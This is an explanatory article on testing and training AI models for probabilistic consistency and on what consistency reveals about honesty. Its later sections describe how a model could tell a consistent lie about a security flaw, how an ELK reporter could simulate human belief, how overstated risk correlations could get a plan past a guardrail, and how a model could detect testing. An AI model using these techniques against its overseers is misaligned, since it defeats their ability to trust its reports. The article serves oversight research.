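Checking every group of three events would take millions of questions per model, so it would help to have models that need less checking. A developer can design a model so that its probabilities can't conflict, or train an existing model so that its probabilities conflict less. The first approach limits which distributions the model can represent compactly, and the second makes later consistency tests less informative.

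### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit is a network of sums and products that computes the probability of a world. In the simplest kind, each input, or leaf, gives the probability of one event. Products multiply their inputs, and sums take weighted averages of theirs. The circuit below covers three events on a winter's day. It has one product for stormy days, one for calm days, and a sum that averages the two.

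| | Stormy day (weight 0.2) | Calm day (weight 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Road closed | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| School closed | 0.7 | 0.05 |

If an event doesn't happen, its leaf gives 1 minus the number in the table. The world where the power fails, the road closes and the school stays open therefore has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0199.

Finding a marginal probability takes one run of the circuit, with the leaves set to 1 for every event the question doesn't specify. The probability of a power cut and a closed road, whatever happens to the school, is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.062. Adding the probabilities of the two worlds, 0.0421 and 0.0199, gives the same answer. A conditional probability takes two runs. The probability of a power cut is 0.14, so the probability that the road closes if the power fails is 0.062/0.14,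 or 44%, compared with 16% overall. The events are independent within each kind of day, but averaging over the two kinds makes them dependent.

This shortcut works only if the circuit meets two structural conditions, as Peharz (2026) explains in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*.

- Decomposability: the inputs of a product have no events in common. Suppose a product multiplied the stormy-day leaf for a power cut by itself. It would give 0.25 for a power cut and 0.25 for no power cut, which add up to 0.5, but setting both leaves to 1 would give 1.
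- Smoothness: the inputs of a sum all cover the same events. Suppose a sum averaged a leaf about the power with a leaf about the road. Its values over the four possible worlds would add up to 2, but setting both leaves to 1 would again give 1.

When both conditions hold, the time needed to compute a marginal is proportional to the number of connections in the circuit. A circuit with 300 events and a million connections needs roughly a million operations per marginal. All its marginals come from one distribution, so they satisfy the sub-case equations exactly and need no testing.

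Some questions remain hard. A single product of 300 leaves can represent 300 fair coins, but finding the probability of an arbitrary logical formula about the coins still requires counting the formula's solutions. *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (2024) notes that finding the most likely world can be hard too. The search becomes easy if the circuit is also deterministic, meaning that in any world at most one input of each sum is above zero. The winter circuit isn't deterministic, because every world is possible on both kinds of day.

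### What circuits can't represent compactly

Circuits include the chains and trees for which small-group tests are exact. Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*, also count all graphical models of bounded treewidth as circuits. A large enough circuit can represent any distribution, but some distributions need a circuit too large to build.

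Suppose $n$ people each get a different one of $n$ seats, and every arrangement is equally likely. Shuffling name cards samples from this distribution. A marginal run counts both outcomes of an open event as 1. If it instead counts "person $i$ gets seat $j$" as some number $a_{ij}$ and the opposite outcome as 1, it returns the permanent of those numbers divided by $n!$. Anthropic and OpenAI proved in November 2026 that no arithmetic circuit of polynomial size computes the permanent (VP ≠ VNP), so a circuit for this distribution must grow faster than any polynomial in $n$.

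Doing more with a circuit requires stricter conditions on its structure. For example, developers can impose a declared relation by multiplying the circuit by another that equals 1 where the relation holds and 0 elsewhere. This is efficient if products that cover the same events split them in the same way in both circuits. But *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) notes that circuits with this property can be less compact.

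Circuits have also tended to fit complex data less well than less restricted models. In a 2023 comparison on small colour photographs, a circuit needed 3.87 bits to encode each colour value, while a neural network without these structural conditions needed 2.88. Peharz argues that the gap has been closing and that circuits often match or beat less restricted models. A more basic limitation for an overseer is that a circuit gives probabilities only for events its designer specified, while people ask a chatbot about anything.

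### Models that fill in any blank

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. Their probabilities for whole texts can't conflict, but only the probability of a text's opening is easy to compute. Finding the chance that the tenth token is "rain", whatever the first nine are, requires adding up the probabilities of every nine-token sequence followed by "rain". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10^42 such sequences.

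A masked language model, such as Google's BERT, predicts hidden words from the visible words on both sides. It gives the conditional probability of any single hidden word in one run, but nothing forces these probabilities to fit one joint distribution. *CONTESTS* (2024) illustrates this with a text of two words, each either "y" or "n". Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that the second word is "y", and 0.9 that the first word is "y" if the second is. Multiplying these gives the text "y y" a probability of 0.81. If the model also gives a probability of 0.1 that the first word is "y", and 0.1 that the second is "y" if the first is, multiplying those gives the same text a probability of 0.01.

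*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) explains the problem by counting the free numbers in each kind of model. An autoregressive model has exactly as many as a joint distribution needs. For a ten-word text, a masked model's predictions of each word from the other nine already contain about ten times as many, so they can easily be inconsistent with each other.

Some any-order models have even more freedom because they read the visible words as a sequence, so the order of those words can affect the prediction. For ten positions, there are 5,120 ways to choose a word to predict and a set of visible words. Counting each reading order separately raises this to about 9.9 million, by a formula in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025).

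Young and colleagues measured the resulting contradictions in models from 2022 and earlier. They gave UL2-20B multiple-choice exam questions with different parts of the text hidden, and it answered two versions of the same question differently 14% of the time on average. They also tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 7,431 sets of four phrases such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". For each set, the model gives eight conditional probabilities, any seven of which determine the eighth. RoBERTa's probability typically differed by a factor of more than two from the value implied by the other seven.

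Newer masked diffusion models start with every word hidden and can reveal the words in any order. Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, measures the gap between two orders as the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they give the same text, which is ln(0.81/0.01), or about 4.4, in the two-word example. Kim proves that for a longer text, the gap between any two orders is a sum of gaps from swapping two adjacent words in the order, so all orders agree if every such swap has a gap of zero. The gaps come from imperfect learning, since a model that had learned the true conditional probabilities of its training text would have none.

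Developers can avoid the conflict by fixing one rule for which words to reveal next. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) shows that each rule gives the same network a different distribution over texts. If the rule is deterministic, computing a text's exact probability takes no longer than generating the text. But the model then has the same problem as an autoregressive model, since computing a marginal again requires adding up the probabilities of a huge number of texts. Models that can reveal words in different orders also need more training computation. Even by *DUEL*'s evaluation method, which is more favorable to these models than the usual one, they needed about nine times as much as an autoregressive model to predict text equally well.

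### Training on the sub-case equations

A marginalization model is a neural network that takes any case, with the open events marked as unknown, and returns its probability in a single run. Liu, Ramadge and Adams (2023), in *Generative Marginalization Models*, train it alongside a second network that gives conditional probabilities. For a case $s$ and a possible outcome $a$ of an open event, they penalize

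$$\big[\log P(s) + \log P(a \mid s) - \log P(s \text{ and } a)\big]^2.$$

If this is zero for both outcomes, the two sub-cases add up to the original case. Ten yes-or-no events have about 37 billion such equations, one for each combination of world, order and step, so the training uses a random sample of them. For data such as images and text, training the conditional network first and then fitting the marginals to it worked better than training both at once.

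The marginalization model was thousands of times faster than an any-order model. On images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, it computed a batch of probabilities in 0.018 seconds, while the any-order model took 132 seconds. The two models' results had a correlation of 0.99. On text, the marginalization model took 0.005 seconds and the any-order model took 41 seconds, with a correlation of 0.945.

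However, a high correlation is weak evidence of consistency. If a model doubled all its probabilities, the correlation would stay the same, but the probabilities of a claim and its negation would add up to 200%. The equations hold only approximately, and errors may be larger in cases unlike those in training. A tester still has to check a sample of the equations, and Liu and colleagues leave designing a network that satisfies them automatically to future work.

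### Penalizing inconsistent answers

A developer can also train an ordinary language model to contradict itself less. Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit as a penalty. A program generates a few worlds and some events built from them, and the model gives a probability for each event. Computing the penalty doesn't require knowing the right answers.

The best bets also show how to change a model's probabilities. In the election example, where the model gives both parties 60%, the bettor sells both tickets, putting half the total stake on each. Lowering either probability by one point reduces the guaranteed profit by half a point, so training lowers both.

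Andrews suggests having a second model write questions that the first is likely to get wrong, and asking each question in several wordings. The model should keep one role throughout a set, such as that of a weather forecaster, because there's no clear reason answers given in different roles should agree. Andrews reports no training experiments. Each set of questions also has to be small, because the linear program needs a list of worlds.

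Training a model only for accuracy can also reduce inconsistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, reinforcement learning that rewarded a model only for its forecasts made it more consistent overall. But the model became less consistent on negation, so developers can't rely on this side effect.

In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for such training. Standard methods score each answer separately, so they can't penalize faults that appear only when answers are compared, such as sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit the user's stated opinion. Pres and colleagues propose adding a general score for groups of answers to the usual training objective. They would keep the usual objective because a model could earn a perfect score with answers too vague to contradict each other. They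 leave open how much a model's other abilities would suffer.

### Why predicting text can leave answers dependent on wording

Dragonevskiy argues that such a penalty is necessary because text prediction alone can reward inconsistency. Suppose half the texts about a claim come from writers who assert it and half from writers who deny it. Those who assert it write formally 70% of the time, and those who deny it do so 30% of the time. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will affirm the claim with 70% probability in a formal context and 30% in an informal one.

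Within each style, the model is consistent, since it gives the negation 30% and 70%. But a bettor can sell a ticket on the claim at 70 cents and buy one at 30 cents, and keep 40 cents whether the claim is true or false. That is 0.20 per dollar staked. (Dragonevskiy states the profit as 0.40, which is the amount per pair of tickets.)

More data or a larger network would not help, because 70% and 30% are the correct predictions for these texts. The training objective never compares the same claim in two contexts. Kim's theorem is compatible with this because it is about the probabilities of words, which perfect learning does make consistent.

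The theorem applies to models trained only to predict text. Developers train chatbots further to give correct or helpful answers, and this training may reduce or remove the dependence on style. Dragonevskiy ran five experiments on small open models to test whether it does.

### Dragonevskiy's experiments

The initial experiment measured four models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for every model, and none exceeded 0.024. The project continued because bets across two question formats earned much more, averaging 0.15 against the smallest model. The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities and people's ages, but the median profits against it were 0.43 on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of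 rivers. Because this analysis came after the planned test had failed, it was a reason to run new experiments, not a confirmation.

The next experiment trained the 1.5B model on factual questions. Half the runs also included a penalty equal to the profit of the best possible trader on two kinds of bet. If the model assigns probability $p$ to a claim and $p'$ to its negation, the trader earns $|p + p' - 1|/2$. If it assigns probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ to the same claim in two formats, the trader earns $|p_1 - p_2|/2$.

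Two of the four runs with the penalty collapsed. Their scores on questions that require a chain of comparisons, such as who is oldest, fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. In one, the model gave everything a probability of 50%. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but no longer matched the truth. The penalty is zero for any consistent answers, right or wrong, so it doesn't prevent either form.

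The third experiment added a calibration term, $(p - t)^2$, where $t$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The term did not apply to claims about invented things, for which 50% is an honest answer. These are the averages for the 1.5B model.

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and penalty | Facts, penalty and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
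| Profit across formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Correct on new facts | 55% | 83% | 79% | 85% |
| Correct on chains of comparisons | 73% | 94% | 70% | 91% |

The "facts and penalty" column comes from the second experiment, where training on facts alone gave 86% and 95% on the last two rows. In the third experiment, eight of the ten runs with all three terms counted as stable, exactly the number required. One of the other two missed the threshold by one percentage point.

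Dragonevskiy credits the calibration term with preventing the collapse. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because the third experiment also saved the model every 200 steps and kept the best version, which could have hidden later failures in some runs. The main runs also used a weaker penalty, although four runs with the original penalty did well too. The calibration term requires claims whose truth is known, so the method no longer has the advantage of working without right answers.

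In the fourth experiment, a small neural network replaced the exact trader. It had to divide its stake among four genuine Dutch books and four decoys based on false relations. It saw only the prices and surface features such as shared words, and it learned to put 75% of its stake on the genuine ones. Training the model against this network reduced inconsistency as much as training against the exact trader did, but the model's score on chains of comparisons averaged only 74%. The network chose from a prepared list, so the experiment doesn't show that it could construct bets from ordinary text.

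The same experiment applied the exact trader and the calibration term to the 7B model. The profit on negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but one of the four runs collapsed. A later trial with a weaker penalty or a stronger calibration term had no collapses in four runs, which suggests that each model size needs its own settings.

The fifth experiment removed the trader and kept the calibration term. The profit across formats was then 0.137, no better than with facts alone, so the improvement across formats came from the trader. On negations, the calibration term alone reduced the profit from 0.282 to 0.118. The full method also halved the profit across formats on Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model.

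Dragonevskiy then measured how confident the original models were, on a scale from 0 (an answer of 50%) to 1 (complete certainty). For every kind of relation, at least nine in ten of the 7B model's answers scored 0.70 or more, meaning they were below about 5% or above about 95%. Many of the claims were about invented people and objects, which the model could know nothing about. Part of the 7B model's apparent consistency therefore came from unjustified certainty, and one can't tell this certainty from knowledge by looking at the guaranteed profit alone.

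### Can making answers consistent hurt accuracy?

Dragonevskiy argues that a consistency penalty needn't conflict with accuracy, because repair by projection always lowers the total squared error, the basis of the Brier score. A flat surface through the repaired answers separates the original answers from every possible world, so the repaired answers are closer to whichever world turns out to be true.

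This holds only if every relation the tester declares is true. In the chess final, a forecaster gave 56% to "X wins the title" and 50% to "Y wins the title", allowing for a shared title. A tester who wrongly declares that they can't both win would repair these to 53% and 47%. If the players do share the title, the total squared error rises from 0.444 to 0.502. Averaged over the four possible outcomes, weighted by the forecaster's probabilities, the error rises by 0.0018, so the repair worsens a forecast that was already consistent.

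Even when the relations are true, the guarantee covers squared error, not the share of correct answers. Dragonevskiy repaired pairs of answers from the untrained 1.5B model, counting an answer as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. The share of correct answers rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for claims and their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for two wordings of the same claim. The repair came from the linear program, which gives the same result for a single pair as using straight-line distance, so the choice of distance can't explain the fall.

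Whether a consistency repair improves a model can depend on the choice of score. Suppose a model gives a true claim 55% in one wording and 35% in another, and the repair changes both to their average, 45%. The total squared error falls from 0.625 to 0.605, but if a probability above 50% counts as a correct answer, the model goes from one correct answer to none.

The guarantee also doesn't cover where training will lead. A repair moves the answers to the nearest consistent list, but any consistent list avoids the penalty, including one that gives every claim 50%. The collapsed runs ended far from the nearest consistent list.

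### When the test becomes the training target

Training models on a consistency test can make a good score weaker evidence that a model is consistent in general. Suppose that before any such training, 80% of models that are consistent in general pass a test on negations, and 20% of other models do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is consistent in general by four. If developers train on negations and the pass rates rise to 99% and 95%, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.04.

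Dragonevskiy's results show that the improvement can be uneven. In the second experiment, training with the penalty cut the profit on negations by about 99%, but the profit on conjunctions, which the penalty didn't cover, only went from 0.070 to 0.069. In the third experiment, some of the benefit spread to other relations. The profit on chains of comparisons fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, even though the penalty covered only pairs of answers.

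The trained model was also less consistent when the wording changed. Dragonevskiy trained Phi-3.5-mini on negations that began "it is not the case that" (in Russian) and then tested it with "it is false that". The median profit was 0.0000076 on the trained wording and 0.0052 on the new wording. The second figure is still far below the 0.126 of a model trained only on facts, but a tester who used the trained wording would have underestimated the inconsistency by a factor of almost 700.

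Developers can keep some relations and wordings out of training and use them only for tests. Doing so gives less protection each time they use the test scores to choose between versions of a model, because this favours versions that happen to do well on those tests. A failure is still as informative as before, and a profit of zero still proves that the tested answers are consistent with each other.

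Pres and colleagues discuss a more serious risk, that training a model to be consistent across many situations might encourage it to form a stable picture of itself and of when people are testing it. A model with bad aims could use that knowledge to appear well behaved. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built to study the problem. They reply that deception becomes harder to sustain as more of a model's answers and actions have to agree. This argument is strongest when an overseer can check some of those answers independently. Otherwise, the training may only remove the contradictions that would have exposed a false account.

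## What an overseer can conclude from a pass or a failure

When a model fails a consistency check, at least one of its answers or one of the tester's declared relations is wrong, but the failure doesn't reveal which. A pass is harder to interpret, because false answers can be consistent with each other.

### Finding the answers that conflict

A minimal inconsistent subset is a group of answers that contradict each other but become consistent if the tester removes any one of them. The stock forecasts described earlier contain one such group of three answers, two about narrow ranges of returns and one about a wide range.

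Software can find a minimal inconsistent subset among hundreds of answers. It starts with the answers on which the bettor stakes money in a Dutch book, because these already contradict each other. It then removes one answer at a time and tests whether the others are still inconsistent. If they are, it discards the removed answer, and if not, it puts it back. Once it has tried every answer, a minimal subset remains. If the bettor stakes money on 40 of 300 answers, this takes 40 more tests.

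The software searches, and a person then judges a handful of statements. For the stock forecasts, the person confirms that the two narrow ranges make up the wide one and that all three questions concern the same stock and day. If so, at least one of the three answers is wrong, regardless of the model's other answers.

A contradiction is less obvious when it takes more statements to produce, so the measure described in *Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement* (2015) gives less weight to larger minimal inconsistent subsets. The 101 answers about neighbouring villages form a single minimal subset, and nobody would spot the problem by reading them. But a person can follow the reason once told that ferry stops can't alternate around a loop with an odd number of villages. For large subsets, the software should therefore supply a short proof along with the answers.

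### Why the other answers can still matter

Ignoring an answer because it belongs to no minimal inconsistent subset is risky. De Bona and Hunter (2025), in *Germane Conflicts*, show why with an invented robbery at a jewellery shop. The salesperson says, "I did not open the safe, and the criminals carried no guns." The security chief says that either the manager or the salesperson opened it, and that the criminals carried guns. The manager denies opening the safe.

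The only minimal inconsistent subset consists of the salesperson's and the security chief's statements, which disagree about the guns. If the salesperson admits that they may have missed the guns, that disagreement is settled, but the three statements still can't all be true, because somebody opened the safe. The manager may be lying, even though they seemed to have nothing to do with the contradiction.

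Suppose a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, and a 40% chance that neither wins. The two 60% answers contradict each other, while the 40% is consistent with either of them alone. If the overseer lowers both parties to 50%, they no longer conflict with each other, but the three answers still add up to 140%. The smallest repair lowers all three by 20 points.

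De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, conclude that minimal inconsistent subsets are unsuitable for analysing inconsistent probabilities. They prove that no measure of inconsistency can be zero only for consistent answers, ignore every answer outside these subsets, and change smoothly with the probabilities.

In the election, for example, suppose the model gives each party just over 50% and still gives 40% to neither winning. The parties' answers are the only minimal inconsistent subset, so a measure that ignores the 40% must be close to zero. If each party gets exactly 50%, their two answers no longer conflict, but all three answers together still do. The measure then has to count the whole 40-point excess, so it jumps.

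Minimal subsets are still a good place to start, as long as the tester repeats the full test after each correction. For a small group of answers, the tester can also calculate how much each one contributes to the inconsistency. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* uses the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a total among the members of a group. The tester adds the answers one at a time, records how much each increases the inconsistency, and averages these increases over every possible order.

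In the election example, the answers have to change by 60 points in total. The Shapley value assigns 23.3 points to each party's answer and 13.3 to "neither". These shares don't show which answer is furthest from the truth. If the correct probabilities were 55%, 43% and 2%, the "neither" answer would have the smallest share but the largest error.

### What people can check

People are not a reliable standard of consistency. Most people given Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 puzzle judged a woman more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. An overseer who compares a model's answers with intuitive estimates may therefore be replacing the model's contradictions with human ones.

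People can usually tell whether three or four probabilities add up, and whether one event implies another if they have the exact rules in front of them. Even then they miss details. One checker, for example, matched two temperature markets that used different weather stations. A reviewer should therefore see each question's title, deadline and source beside the relation being checked.

Contradictions that take several steps to derive are much harder to spot. In the example where A, B and C each have a probability of 50% and no two can happen together, a reviewer who sees all six answers may not notice the problem but can confirm it from the eight-row table. The software should provide that table or an equally simple argument, because a reviewer learns little from a guaranteed profit of 1/12 without seeing where it comes from.

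### From consistency to honesty

A pass can seem to support a much larger conclusion, by an argument with two premises:

1. The model's answers are consistent.
2. A model that was deceiving its overseer would have trouble keeping its answers consistent.

The conclusion is that the model is probably honest.

Few tests establish that an AI's probabilities are consistent across all the answers that matter. A test that stops early can miss inconsistencies, and even an exact test covers only the questions the tester asked.

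The second premise is false for some kinds of deception. Suppose a model believes that a program has a 95% chance of containing a security flaw but wants to report 5%. It can divide the weight of every world with a flaw by 19 and multiply the weight of every other world by 19. The weights still add up to 1, so they form a valid distribution. For any event E, the model then reports

$$\frac{P(E \text{ and flaw})}{19} + 19\,P(E \text{ and no flaw}),$$

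where $P$ stands for its real beliefs. Each false answer takes only two honest probabilities to compute, so this lie costs about twice as much computation as telling the truth. The false answers are as consistent as the honest ones, however many questions the overseer asks.

To stay consistent, the model has to extend the lie to related questions. Suppose a certain input crashes half of all flawed programs but never crashes a sound one. An honest model would give the crash a probability of 47.5%, but the lying model has to give it 2.5%, because only flawed programs crash on that input. If the overseer runs the program on that input and it crashes, that result was 19 times as likely under the honest answer as under the false one.

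Consistency checks are most useful against deception when the overseer can verify some of the related answers independently. An AI that lies about a flaw in a program doesn't risk being caught this way if the flaw has no observable effect before the program is in use.

Passing a consistency check is weak evidence that a model is honest. Models with no apparent reason to deceive fail many of these checks, so deceptive models don't have to be very consistent to do as well as honest ones. For example, if 30% of honest models and 25% of deceptive ones pass a test, a pass multiplies the odds of honesty by only 1.2. The factor may be closer to 1 if developers have trained on the test.

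The argument also doesn't cover models that are neither honest nor trying to deceive anyone. A model may have learned to give the answers people would believe.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes such a model. An AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

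The developers want the reporter to translate the predictor's conclusions into words, but they can train it only on cases where people know the right answer. In those cases, a reporter that works out what a person who saw the video would believe does just as well. Christiano and colleagues call the first reporter a direct translator and the second a human simulator. If the people who label the training data make any mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes.

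Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still there, and then takes the diamond. The predictor has to represent the screen to predict the video correctly, so a direct translator would report the theft. A person watching the video would see nothing wrong, so the human simulator might give 98% to "the diamond is in the room" and 2% to "the diamond is gone".

In Christiano and colleagues' simplified setting, people reason with a Bayesian network, so the human simulator's answers about one video all come from a single distribution and are consistent. The simulator would pass every consistency check on that video and still be wrong about the diamond.

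Christiano and colleagues consider comparing a reporter's answers about different videos. Tampering might be obvious in one video and invisible in another, even when the situations are nearly identical. A reporter that mentions tampering only when people can see it would look suspicious. This comparison goes beyond consistency in de Finetti's sense because answers about two separate situations aren't logically related, so someone has to judge that the situations are similar enough to deserve similar answers.

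Consistency checks might favour honesty, because a dishonest reporter would have to check its story against a vast number of other situations. But Christiano and colleagues expect that some dishonest strategy would still look consistent, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They also suspect that finding this strategy could take less computation than honest translation, because the difficulty of looking consistent to people depends mostly on how people think, while honest translation gets harder as the predictor becomes more complex. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and leave open the possibility that some consistency check would give honesty a large advantage.

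Rewarding answers that vary more between situations wouldn't solve the problem either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. With these it picks one possible world that fits the video, giving each world the probability a person would assign it, and answers every question as if that world were real. Its answers are consistent within each situation and vary between situations, but they contain nothing the predictor has learned about the diamond.

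### Two hundred small risks

Even honest and consistent answers may not settle a safety decision. Suppose an overseer sets a guardrail, a rule that blocks any plan whose predicted chance of causing harm exceeds 0.01. A model gives each step of a 200-step plan a 0.0001 chance of causing harm. The plan's total chance of harm could then be anywhere from 0.0001, if either every step causes harm or none does, to 0.02, if at most one step can cause harm. The answers therefore don't determine whether the guardrail should block the plan.

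| How the risks are related | Chance of any harm |
|---|---|
| If one step causes harm, all of them do | 0.0001 |
| The steps form 50 groups of four; a whole group causes harm together, and no two groups ever do | 0.005 |
| The steps are independent | 0.0198 |
| No two steps ever cause harm together | 0.02 |

The plan passes in the first two cases and fails in the others. A model could give any total from 0.0001 to 0.02 without contradicting its other answers, so the overseer can't use a consistency check to decide whether to approve the plan.

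More questions can narrow the range. For each pair of consecutive steps, the overseer can ask how likely it is that both cause harm. The spanning-tree rule from the prediction markets caps the total at the sum of the single risks minus the sum of these 199 probabilities. If the model gives 0.00006 to each pair, the total is at most 0.02 − 0.01194 = 0.00806, and the plan passes. This conclusion still depends on the answers being correct. A model could get the plan approved by overstating how often the harms coincide.

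A verification gap that would be trivial in an election forecast can also make the check useless when the risks are this small. Suppose the overseer hasn't asked for the total, and the test can't rule out a repair that changes each answer by 0.001. Each step's risk could then be as high as 0.0011, and the total as high as 22%.

### Scientist AI

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present Scientist AI, the fullest current proposal for an AI whose safety rests on honest probabilities. They give requirements and proofs for the design but haven't yet built the complete system.

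Software first rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. Measurements and proved theorems count as facts. Most other text becomes a record that somebody said something. For example, the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth is accelerating upward becomes evidence that the society made this claim, and the model has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This step aims to keep the model from learning to repeat whatever people say.

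The design then has three main parts.

- The predictor gives a probability for any statement in any context. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that results from starting with a broad prior over explanations of the world and updating on all the data.
- The explainer suggests other statements that bear on the question. The predictor gives these their own probabilities and can average over them to get a better answer.
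- The guardrail uses the predictor to compare the chance of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it withholds the answer. If releasing it increases the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more, the system withholds it.

Training removes inconsistencies, but its goal is to make every answer match the posterior. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, must be zero only when every answer matches. A model whose answers agree with each other yet understate the chance of a security flaw would pass a consistency check, but its loss would be above zero.

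Bengio and colleagues also forbid any training signal that depends on what happens after the predictor releases its answers. The predictor can forecast the effects of its answers, but training never rewards it for causing one outcome rather than another. They call such a predictor "disinterested".

### Why coordinated deception should raise the loss

Suppose the predictor tries to hide the danger in a laboratory plan by giving harm a probability of 0.01 when asked directly. The explainer suggests a possible cause, a leaking seal. The predictor gives the leak a probability of 0.3, and gives harm a probability of 0.5 with a leak and 0.01 without one. Together these imply a probability of harm of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.157, which conflicts with the direct answer and raises the loss. The predictor could instead lower the probability of a leak, but that answer also has to fit the pressure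 readings, the maintenance records and everything else in the data.

Bengio and colleagues focus on harms that require many such underestimates, or a few very large ones. They argue that only a tiny share of all predictors with a given loss make the right combination of errors, and that training has no reason to seek those predictors out. Their main theorem puts this as

$$\text{chance that training gives a dangerous predictor} \;\le\; C \times R.$$

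Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a trillion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion.

They illustrate how small $R$ might be with a hypothetical guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm to 100 users requires the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous replies to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors make each of these errors and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all of them is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

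Bengio and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence matters a lot, though, because one mistake can cause many errors. The lying model changed one probability, which altered its answers about every event related to the flaw. A guardrail that had learned to report what people would believe could underestimate every danger that people can't see. In both cases, 10,000 errors have one cause, so multiplying their separate probabilities gives the wrong answer. The product $C \times R$ is still a valid bound, but nobody has shown that it is small for a real system.

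Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully solved eliciting latent knowledge. The explainer can reveal only what the predictor can output in words. They reply that a hidden process would still have to distort the guardrail's answers, and that their argument covers those distortions whatever causes them.

They also recognise that small risks can add up. Suppose each answer adds 0.02 to the log-odds of harm, as a rise from 1% to 1.02% does. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would release each answer, but if 200 such increases add up, the chance of harm goes from 1% to about 36%. They therefore require a separate limit on the risk from the whole deployment, and say that developers must check or assume that even the ideal posterior stays within it.

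### When nobody can compute the inconsistency

Bengio and colleagues write that in practice their predictor "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution". It has to answer an enormous range of questions, and computing the exact posterior is generally infeasible.

They reply that their accuracy claims describe what happens as data and computation increase, and don't guarantee exact answers from any real system. They also say that the explainer can reduce errors by concentrating on the statements that matter most for a question, and that the guardrail can use a stricter threshold to allow for the remaining error and withhold answers when the uncertainty is large. Finally, they argue that approximation error doesn't give the predictor a goal, because a predictor that falls short of the posterior for lack of computing power still isn't rewarded for steering events.

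The last reply is the strongest, since the safety argument is mainly about hidden goals. A stricter threshold helps only if developers know roughly how large the error is, and that is hard to measure.

Richardson, Halpern and De Sa (2023), in *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*, study that problem for a general kind of model. A probabilistic dependency graph is a collection of probabilities and conditional probabilities that may conflict, each with a weight for how much confidence it deserves. It can also include claims about which events influence which others. Leaving those claims aside, its degree of inconsistency is

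$$\min_{\mu} \sum_a \beta_a\, D(\mu \,\|\, p_a),$$

where $\mu$ ranges over all joint distributions, $\beta_a$ is the weight on statement $a$, and $D$ is the relative entropy, a measure of how far $\mu$ is from the probabilities $p_a$ in that statement.

The model discussed earlier gave 99% and 50% for two wordings of the same question. With a weight of 1 on each answer, the degree of inconsistency is about 0.51. It would be zero if the two answers were equal.

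Richardson and colleagues prove that computing a graph's degree of inconsistency is equivalent to computing probabilities from the graph. Bayesian networks are a special case of these graphs, and computing their exact probabilities is #P-hard, so computing the exact degree of inconsistency is also #P-hard in general. If the graph has a small treewidth, their algorithm runs in polynomial time, roughly the fourth power of the number of variables. The graph for a predictor that answers questions on subjects as varied as medicine and politics is unlikely to have a small treewidth.

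Oliver Richardson is an author of both papers, and the Scientist AI proposal cites his work on inconsistency as the basis for the AI's training. But the AI's developers couldn't expect to compute the total inconsistency of a large predictor, so they would have to estimate it from a sample of questions, as a tester does.

### What an untested region changes

Sampling leaves some kinds of question almost untested. Bengio and colleagues require training to give a minimum total weight to questions about harm, but particular kinds of harm can still get very little of that weight. Suppose 1% of training questions concern harm, but only one in 10 billion concerns a new kind of laboratory accident. If the loss on a single question is at most 10, being completely wrong about these accidents adds at most a billionth to the average loss.

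This undermines the premise that dangerous errors raise the loss enough to be rare among the best predictors. If a predictor has almost no loss, most of its remaining errors may be in places the loss barely covers, and $R$ may be much larger there than the chatbot example suggests. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that dangerous predictors become less rare if the errors that make them dangerous have little effect on the loss.

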